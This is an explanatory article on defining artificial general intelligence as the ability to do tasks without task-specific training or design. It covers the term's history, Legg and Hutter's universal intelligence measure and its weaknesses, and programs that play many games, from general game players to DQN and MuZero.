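# Artificial general intelligence as the ability to do tasks without task-specific training or design

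## What it means to do a task without being trained or designed for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. Researchers disagree about how broad those abilities must be and whether any existing system has them, but many of their definitions require the system to handle tasks that nobody trained or designed it to do. This requirement distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, the usual name for software that does only one job, often extremely well.

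A chess program strong enough to beat any human cannot play draughts, though draughts uses the same board and has simpler rules, because the program has no way to take in new rules. A programmer has to write new code for the legal moves and for judging positions, or train a second system. A person who has never seen draughts can read the rules, lose a few games and play passably within an evening. The person will play draughts much worse than the program plays chess, but can learn the game without being redesigned for it.

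*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, includes a scale of generality. The lowest level is mastery of a single task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related ones. A chess program belongs there however well it plays. The science journalist George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats strength and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing) were barely articulate but general.

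### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). The paper used it for machines that could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle, and that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Under this definition, engineers could still prepare the machine for each job separately, but the number of jobs makes that look hopeless.

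The name was coined a second time around 2002. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. Voss (2002) used the new term in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, and described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

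In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) asked for systems that can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This requirement is stricter than Gubrud's. A machine with ten thousand separately prepared skills might meet his, but it would fail this one if given a problem its makers had not foreseen. IEEE's current reference page, *Artificial general intelligence*, states the condition most directly, saying that competence should transfer across tasks "rather than being confined to the problems it was trained or engineered to solve".

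The condition is common but not universal. The roughly forty people at the field's first workshop in 2006 had no consensus on what AGI was, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, adopts a working definition of AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. This definition does not depend on how the system acquired its skill.

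### Training, prompts and tests

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that compute their output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. An automatic procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this on up to billions of examples, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed.

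The desired outputs can come from people who label examples by hand or from the data itself, as when the training procedure hides a word in a sentence and the network has to predict it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats this second method, self-supervision, as the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. Developers train such a model only to predict words, yet it becomes able to do many other things. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose.

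In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a score, called a reward, rather than a desired output to copy. For example, it might receive plus one for winning a game and minus one for losing. The training procedure adjusts the program's weights so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more likely. A program can learn chess this way without seeing any human games, but someone has to supply the game and decide what earns a reward.

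A prompt is the text or other material that a user gives the system when asking it to do a task. It can include instructions, background or a few solved examples. It affects what the system does on that occasion without changing its weights.

Researchers measure the results with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To keep a system from scoring well by memory alone, they use a held-out test, made up of tasks that were not used in training. This gives only limited assurance that the system can do tasks it was not trained for, because the held-out tasks usually come from the same source as the training tasks. For example, if a chess program does well on positions that were not in its training data, that is evidence that it has learned chess rather than a list of positions, but not that it can play draughts.

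### Four kinds of help

People can help a machine with a task by writing a program for it, training the machine on it, giving instructions or examples at the start, or stepping in during the work. The strength of a claim that a system did something "without task-specific training or design" depends on which of these four kinds of help it rules out. The table uses an unfamiliar board game as an example.

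| Help that people give | What it looks like for a new board game | May people give it, on the weaker reading? | May people give it, on the stronger reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for the task | An engineer writes code for the legal moves and for judging positions | No | No |
| Training on the task | The system plays a million practice games, and the results change its weights | No | No |
| Instructions or examples at the time of use | The prompt contains the rulebook and a sample game | Yes | No |
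| Help during the work | Somebody corrects an illegal move or suggests a better one | Yes | No |

The weaker reading is the natural one for IEEE's wording, "trained or engineered". Only that reading fits the person learning draughts, who read the rules and very likely had an opponent point out a mistake or two. The stronger reading sets a higher standard for a machine than that person met, so a system that fails it may still learn as people ordinarily do. People sometimes do manage without any help, as when a new tenant works out the heating controls by pressing buttons. A machine in that position has to discover what the goal is, try things and notice its own errors. Discussions of generality therefore often turn to agency, the capacity to pursue goals by gathering information, planning, acting and correcting course. Agency is different from autonomy, which is the freedom that people allow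 a system.

Intermediate positions are possible too. An employer might happily write a page of instructions and still want nobody to have to watch the work.

Applying the table to a real system raises two difficulties. The first is deciding what counts as training on the task. Suppose a system has practised a hundred board games and is now given a new one. Its developers trained it on this kind of task but not on this game, and people dispute how far the new game must differ from the old ones to count as untrained. Language models make the question especially hard, since their training text may include many books on draughts. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that a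 truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. His objection is close to François Chollet's detailed argument that enough data can produce skill without general intelligence.

The other difficulty is that help can move from one row of the table to another. Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that choosing a prompt, a fine-tuning method and the documents to feed a model are all human decisions about the task, much like the settings engineers used to adjust by hand. Kriuk writes that "the human has been moved, not removed." This argument goes too far if it is taken as an objection to all prompting, since explaining the rules of draughts to someone is also help, and no one infers that the listener cannot learn games. But it is a good reason to look at how much work went into the prompt. If engineers spent a week tuning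 instructions for one task, the result belongs in the table's first row, with the code.

### Early attempts at generality

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early attempt to build a program that was not tied to one subject. Newell and Simon (1958), who developed it with J. C. Shaw, presented it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS uses means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation cannot yet be applied, the program sets a subgoal of making it applicable and works on that subgoal in the same way.

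*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on theories of learning, reproduces a run of the program on a logic problem. Near the end, the program has the expression "(P or Q) and R" and needs "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the left-hand parts differ, applies a rule that reverses the order of P and Q, compares the expressions again, and stops because they are identical. A little earlier, it had dropped a subgoal for being no easier than one it already had.

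The same routine could work on different puzzles, but for each new kind of problem, people had to describe the objects, the permitted operations and the differences that mattered, and to state which operations reduced which differences. In the terms of the table, GPS needed no training, but it needed design for every task. The designers had moved that work from the central program to the description they gave it. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, also point out that GPS did no learning. It solved the Towers of Hanoi (moving a stack of discs between pegs) and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, which they do not regard as general problems.

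John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed AI programs' lack of generality in his 1971 Turing Award lecture, published in revised form in 1987 as "Generality in Artificial Intelligence". He observed that extending a program slightly often meant rewriting it, starting with the data structures, and that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. He credited the General Problem Solver (GPS) with separating the machinery of goals and subgoals from the particular subject, but thought it had failed to be general because most problems do not come as expressions to transform by fixed rules.

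In the mid-1980s, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out to build the missing store of everyday knowledge by hand, with a large team of specialists typing it into the computer in a logical notation. This took an enormous amount of design, but not for any single task. Pennachin and Goertzel judged that the project had produced a useful database and a complicated, highly specialised program for drawing inferences, but had drifted away from AGI. They were promoting a rival system, so their judgment is not neutral.

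The best-known AI success of those decades was a system designed for a single task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, a few months before Gubrud presented his paper. Its engineers had built chips specifically for chess, written and tuned the rules for scoring positions, and worked with grandmasters on its openings. Almost everything that made it strong falls in the first row of the table. It could not learn draughts from a rulebook, and nobody had intended it to. Goertzel disliked the label "weak AI" partly because it applied to Deep Blue, which was a strong chess player.

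Games attracted researchers because the rules limit what a program has to deal with. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, this makes games better to study first than the full complexity of reality. But the same limits let designers anticipate everything that can happen, so winning one game is poor evidence of generality.

### Why anyone asks for it

One practical reason for the condition is that nobody can list the world's tasks in advance. The designer of a chess program knows every legal move before the first game, but the manager of a mine, one of Gubrud's examples, meets faults, accidents and regulations that did not exist when the job began. If a machine can do only what its makers prepared it for, people have to notice when something else comes up and deal with it themselves.

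The other reason is the amount of work involved. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, a new task usually means rebuilding a task-specific model from scratch, whereas fine-tuning only modifies a model that already works. Kriuk lists twelve kinds of decision that an engineer faces in building a modern system, from the type of network to the rule for stopping training, and estimates, without giving data, that a typical project involves at least fifty choices. After IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, adapting its technology to insurance or call centres still required substantial reprogramming, and people had to score the relevant data by hand.

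But general systems are expensive too. Suppose one costs *G* to build and *g* to set up for each further task, while a specialised system costs *s* per task. If *g* is smaller than *s*, the general system is cheaper only once the number of tasks exceeds *G*/(*s* − *g*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for specialisation on other grounds as well, objecting that definitions of AGI modelled on human abilities are not really general. Pennachin and Goertzel accept much of this, noting that people are efficient at seeing, talking and dealing with one another but fall back on slow methods such as mathematics for many other problems. They expect any AGI with similarly limited resources to have specialities of its own.

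The case for specialisation still leaves room for the ability to learn. According to the same 2026 paper, a definition based on learning or adapting has a clear measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. In the arithmetic above, *g* depends largely on that speed and on what people still have to supply. If every new task takes weeks of prompt-writing and constant supervision, *g* rises towards *s*, and most of the economic case for a general system disappears.

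## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence across all environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later sought a mathematical definition of intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized psychologists' definitions of human intelligence in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Because many of the psychologists had stressed learning and adaptation, Legg and Hutter inferred that an intelligent individual has to cope with situations that nobody could wholly anticipate. Many definitions of AGI include a similar condition. Legg and Hutter then turned their one-sentence definition into a formula for scoring any agent.

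### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formula, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter describe the agent as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. A similar rule describes the environment.

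In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses before each toss of two coins how many heads will come up, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins favour one side strongly enough, a good agent will notice the bias after a number of rounds, without being told, and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter considered two ways of giving the agent a goal other than through rewards. Designers could build the goal in, but then the agent would have only that one. Or a tester could explain the goal in words, but this would rule out any agent without a good command of language, including dogs and cats. Rewards avoid both problems, as treats do in animal training. But when an agent fails, the tester cannot easily tell whether it could not solve the task or never worked out what the task was.

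The agent's result in one environment, *V*, is the total reward it receives there on average. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. Researchers more often keep the total finite by reducing the weight of later rewards at a fixed rate. But a fixed rate limits how far ahead it is worth planning, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

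### The formula

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" of environments consists of every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so no average can count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

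To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits would almost certainly need an enormously long program. Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−*K*). The full score, which they call universal intelligence, is

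Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and the sum runs over all the environments. To calculate it, one would multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results.

Deep Blue scores low on this measure. It would earn a lot of reward in chess, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue would earn little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because many environments contain some regularity that such a table can capture.

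An agent that plans does better still. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, resting at the bottom of a playground slide earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

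The measure therefore treats intelligence as a property of agents. Legg and Hutter criticise tests that only require predicting the next item in a sequence, because success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". An agent scores well by trying things out, planning, and changing course when the results are poor, which are the main parts of agency. The set-up also comes close to the stronger reading of "without task-specific training or design", because the agent has only its observations and rewards to go on, with no explanation beforehand or help during the task.

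However, under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent can succeed through either a clever algorithm or a huge table of answers worked out in advance. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent could nearly match AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do in the opening steps, provided that later rewards count for little. Such a table would be impossibly large in practice. Ordinary preparation is hopeless because there are too many environments to write a program for each, but how well this protects the measure depends on the weights given to the environments.

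### A toy example

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest and earns nothing in the others. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Added to specialist's score | Generalist's reward | Added to generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
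| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0375 |
| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.25** | | **0.19** |

The specialist scores higher, although it can do only one thing, because the simplest environment carries 79% of the total weight. The generalist would need to get a result of about 0.79 in every environment to match it. Improving the generalist's result in the simplest environment from 0.6 to 0.61 would raise its score more than improving its result in the most complex one from 0.6 to a perfect 1. A specialist in the most complex environment would score only 0.0039. Deep Blue's score is therefore low partly because chess is complex, as well as because Deep Blue is narrow, and a designer who only wanted a high score could start by preparing an agent for the simplest environments.

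The example exaggerates the problem because it has only one environment at each level of complexity. In the full sum, complex environments far outnumber simple ones, and their combined weight can be large.

Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They still weight environments by complexity, because they want agents to benefit on average from following Occam's razor and preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

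### Complexity depends on the programming language

Nobody can calculate *K* in general. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it produces, but some programs never stop, and no procedure can always tell which ones. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. They compare their definition to that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but this is no reason to change the definition. For a test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing *K* with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

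The choice of programming language is a more serious difficulty. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Any such machine can imitate any other with a suitable translator, so changing machines changes *K* by at most the length of a translator. That change is small relative to a *K* in the millions, but a difference of only ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy example, if another language describes the 8-bit environment in 2 bits and the 2-bit environment in 8, the specialist's score falls from 0.25 to 0.0039 while the generalist's stays at 0.19, so the generalist now ranks higher.

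Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of reference machine can distort scores almost without limit. In their example environment, one first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. They make AIXI's first action the one that leads to hell, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI, the best possible agent on the original machine, then scores close to zero. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

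A bad choice can harm AIXI's behaviour as well as its score, since AIXI's initial expectations come from the same kind of weighting. Leike and Hutter construct expectations under which any departure from some prescribed behaviour will probably lead to "hell", a state with no further reward. AIXI then sticks to the prescribed behaviour as long as the reward is tolerable, and never discovers that the expectation was false. If the prescribed behaviour is to predict one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. An agent facing an unseen task depends on its starting assumptions until it has explored, and bad assumptions can stop it from exploring.

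Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter had suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among them to make little difference to the scores of highly capable agents. But nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open how to choose the standard.

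Legg and Veness (2011) give another reply in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They expect AIXI to score well on any reference machine if agents may practise on sample environments before the test. This may solve the problem for AIXI, but it allows agents to train on the kind of task that the test will contain.

### Attempts at a usable test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test that would work for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. An examiner could stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. The test adjusts its environments to the examinee's level. To make a small sample informative, each environment must respond immediately, separate good agents from bad ones, and have balanced expected scores. The test also gives complex environments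 more weight than Legg and Hutter's measure does, which reduces the specialist's advantage in the toy example.

In 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others compared people with a learning program in small environments of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than tabular Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. They suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. A test that cannot distinguish people from tabular Q-learning probably misses most of what people mean by general intelligence, though someone who believes in the test could conclude instead that people are less general than they think.

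Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), stays closer to the formula. They generate random programs in a programming language with eight basic symbols and use each program as an environment. Shorter programs come up more often, which weights the environments without anyone having to calculate *K*. The agent plays in each environment for a fixed number of steps, and its score is its average total reward. They reverse the rewards in half the programs so that an agent acting at random scores zero, and they discard programs that run too long in any step.

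Legg and Veness compared random choice, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. Over 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because its more complicated model of the world took longer to learn. Giving it more time to search through possible futures consistently raised its score. Changing details of the programs' language, such as the number of symbols on its tape, had little effect on the results.

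Almost 40% of the environment programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had twenty or more, and many of those with thirty seemed incomprehensible to them. Complex environments therefore did contribute to the measured score in practice. Legg and Veness acknowledge that one reference machine is a single data point, but they find it somewhat reassuring that it was the first one they tried.

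They also discuss using a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the environments would resemble real-world problems. That would make the scores more relevant, but such a machine is much harder to build. Veness later helped create the Arcade Learning Environment, which uses Atari video games instead of random programs.

### The argument that generality is impossible

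Some critics object that no agent can be good at everything, so there is no general ability to measure. They usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. For example, if a sequence of zeros and ones begins 0, 0, 0, and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a predictor that continues the pattern is right as often as one that breaks it. If the same holds at every later step, no amount of experience improves the predictions.

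Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply, because their measure gives more weight to environments with simple regularities, where a pattern that has held so far is more likely to hold again. They are right, but the score then depends on the weighting, and therefore on the reference machine. The theorem shows that successful learning needs some assumption about the world, but not that each task needs a different one.

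Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv make a broader case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They cite the theorem, but they also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This argument works if effort on one task doesn't help with the others, but often it does. A child who learns long addition, for example, can add infinitely many pairs of numbers. The paper also recommends self-supervised learning as a source of generic knowledge, and "world models", internal models that a system can use to plan. Both would be of little use if nothing carried over between tasks.

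Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks for more precision instead of less generality. On this account, "the system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and how much computing power, memory, time and data the system may use. Majumdar derives four results:

- There is no notion of generality that holds for every distribution of tasks.
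- An arbitrarily small change in the distribution can cost a system its status as an AGI.
- With finite resources, skill cannot transfer without limit from one family of tasks to another.
- No computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI, and a system cannot reliably certify itself either.

The result about small changes is partly a consequence of using a yes-or-no definition. Suppose an AGI must succeed on 95% of tasks and a system only just does. Making its worst tasks slightly more common would put it below 95%, though nobody using it would notice. The need to specify a range of tasks is harder to avoid. No system could solve every problem, because some problems have no algorithm that solves them. If an AGI must instead solve every problem of some kind, the definition depends mostly on which kind is chosen.

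Legg and Hutter's formula meets most of Majumdar's demands, once someone has chosen a reference machine. It specifies the environments, their weights and the scoring, but sets no limit on computing resources. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out such a limit, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make anyone call it more intelligent than the person.

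### General and universal intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a better goal than AGI. They define it as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans cannot do at all. They measure it by speed of adaptation, which is close to Chollet's "skill-acquisition efficiency". They also criticise Legg and Hutter for stressing ability over adaptability. This criticism is only partly fair, because *V* includes the rewards an agent earns while it is still learning, so slow learning lowers the score. But *V* combines speed of learning with eventual skill, and a direct measure of adaptation could separate them.

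The word "important" has much the same role in this proposal as the weights have in the formula. People have to decide which tasks matter, and a different choice could put a different system ahead. It is reasonable for people to decide this, but the new goal still depends on a chosen set of tasks as much as AGI does.

Their case against AGI also relies on the claim that humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him easily. In their view, he seems good at chess only because other people are worse. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun that arguing this way confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis argued that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. According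 to Goldfeder and colleagues, he called brains "extremely general".

They answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. They are right about these limits, which weakens Hassabis's appeal to what a brain could do with unlimited resources. Their claim about the fraction is less persuasive because it counts every possible problem equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs them solved. Carlsen's defeats show that a machine can play one game much better than a person, which does not mean that he could not learn draughts, bookkeeping or Portuguese.

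A system could therefore count as general because it can learn most of the things that people learn, even if it does poorly in the great majority of computable environments. It would need to start with a lot of knowledge about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents with such knowledge do better on Earth than AIXI would, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. Google's driving system would be safer, though it would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving. An AGI of roughly human breadth would fall between the two. It would know enough about roads, objects and people to learn to drive in a reasonable number of lessons, but it would not have a program that engineers had written for driving.

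## Programs that learn or play many games

Games gave researchers their first practical test of generality. Legg and Hutter's formula requires an agent's results in every computable environment, which nobody can collect. But people have already invented thousands of games, each with its own rules and a way to tell who did well. Whether a program that plays many games is general depends on what its makers supplied for each one.

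### New rules without practice

In 2005 Stanford's Logic Group announced an annual competition in general game playing. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) write in *The International General Game Playing Competition* that a program in this field should learn to play a wide variety of games skilfully from the rules alone. At the start of a match, the organisers' computer sends each program the rules and gives it a fixed time to analyse them. The program must then make each move within a time limit, and its programmers cannot intervene. Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, stress that the games must be previously unseen.

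The organisers write the rules in the Game Description Language, a notation based on logic. These four lines come from a description of noughts and crosses, in which "<=" means "if", "b" means blank and capital letters stand for anything that fits:

```
init(cell(1,1,b))
legal(P, mark(M,N)) <= true(cell(M,N,b)) & true(control(P))
next(cell(M,N,x)) <= does(white, mark(M,N)) & true(cell(M,N,b))
goal(white,100) <= line(x)
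```

The top line makes the first square blank at the start. The next one allows a player to mark any blank square on their turn. If White marks a blank square, it then contains an X, and White gets the full 100 points for a line of Xs. Further rules define a line as a row, column or diagonal. According to *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020), the language can describe any finite, turn-based game without chance or hidden information, but has no built-in concept of a board, a pack of cards or even addition. Replacing "cell" and "mark" with nonsense words throughout would not change how the program handles the game.

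Having the rules does not tell a program which moves are good, and nobody can supply advice on strategy for an unknown game. Many general players therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing the game out many times. The program builds a tree of possible positions by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that are already in the tree, preferring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
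2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. From there it plays to the end of the game, usually at random.
4. It records the result for every move it followed in the tree.

When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. A standard version of the first step gives each move a score of

average result + *C* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, and *C* is a constant that controls how much it explores. Suppose *C* is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average result of 0.6, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so it next tries the move with the worse record, because that record rests on less evidence.

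The method needs only a game's rules, and it became one of the most effective in the competition, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (2019). But random play can mislead it when a promising move has a single strong reply that random opponents rarely find.

General game players meet the weaker reading of "without task-specific training or design", since all they get is a set of instructions at the start. But the tasks are all of one kind, and the instructions are unusually complete. They specify every legal move and its result, so a program can simulate play without risk and doesn't need to discover anything by experiment. People first have to translate the task into logic, as with the General Problem Solver.

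### Learning from the screen and the score

Video games can be used to test programs without giving them written rules. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that connects a program to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions up to 60 times a second. Its reward is usually the change in the score. Other people had designed the games for human players, so the researchers could not tailor the rules to their programs.

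Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their learning methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others picked at random from a list of suitable ones. They had not adjusted the methods for these 50 games, but the programs practised on each one for 5,000 rounds before the test. The procedure could still reveal design that favoured particular games. A method that tried to detect objects on the screen did reasonably well on the first five games and much worse on the rest, which suggests that its design suited those five.

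They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, using a copy of the game to test moves before making them. In *Asterix*, it scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning program. It took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which covered a twelfth of a second of play. The difference in scores shows how much a perfect simulator helps, even when a program has no other information about the game.

DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and tested an improved version on 49 Atari games in 2015. DQN is a form of Q-learning that estimates the reward for each action with a neural network instead of a table. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random, especially early in training.

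Suppose the program estimates that moving left will bring 5 points in all. It moves left, gains 1 point, and estimates that the best action on the next screen will bring 6 more. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, the new estimate for moving left is 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94. This is a better estimate because it includes a point the program actually gained, although the estimate of 6 may be wrong. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its estimate for that screen and action slightly from 5 towards 6.94. Over many repetitions, accurate estimates spread backwards from the moments when the program scores to the earlier actions that made scoring possible.

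DQN also stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them, because successive screens are nearly identical and it would keep learning the same thing from them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN performed far worse without this store.

They report that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On more than half of the games, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester's score as 100%. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would destroy bricks from behind.

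DQN used the same network design and settings for every game, but it started each one with fresh weights and trained for about 200 million frames, or 38 days of continuous play at normal speed. The human tester had practised for about two hours. The weights DQN learned for *Breakout* were no use for *Boxing*. DeepMind had therefore built a general method for producing specialised players, so engineers did not have to write a new program for each game but still had to train the network on it.

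Later systems needed less help from engineers:

- **Agent57 (2020)** learns when to explore and how far ahead to plan, which engineers had previously fixed in advance. DQN had made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get past several dangers before scoring at all. Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set, though with far more practice than DQN had.
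- **MuZero (2019)** removed the need for a simulator. Its predecessor AlphaZero had mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but it used the exact rules to look ahead. MuZero learns its own model of what its moves lead to and searches with that.
- **DreamerV3 (2023)** removed the need to readjust the settings for each kind of task. With one fixed set, it learned more than 150 tasks, including how to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without any human examples. It practises largely inside a model of the game that it has learned.

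All three still trained separately for each game or task. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as less general than the competition programs because engineers had to design its network's inputs and outputs by hand for each game. The competition programs generate the equivalent from the game's rules.

Atari scores can also overstate what a program has learned. The original console has almost no randomness, so a program might succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that researchers tested their programs in very different ways, and recommended making the console sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the program chose. This defeats a memorised sequence but doesn't change the game itself.

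### Small changes to a familiar game

Changing a game shows more directly what a program has learned. In *Schema Networks* (2017), researchers trained a widely used learning program on ordinary *Breakout* and then altered the layout, for example by putting a wall in the middle. The ball still behaved as before, but the program struggled. The researchers' own system, which learned causes and effects and used them to plan, did better on all the variations.

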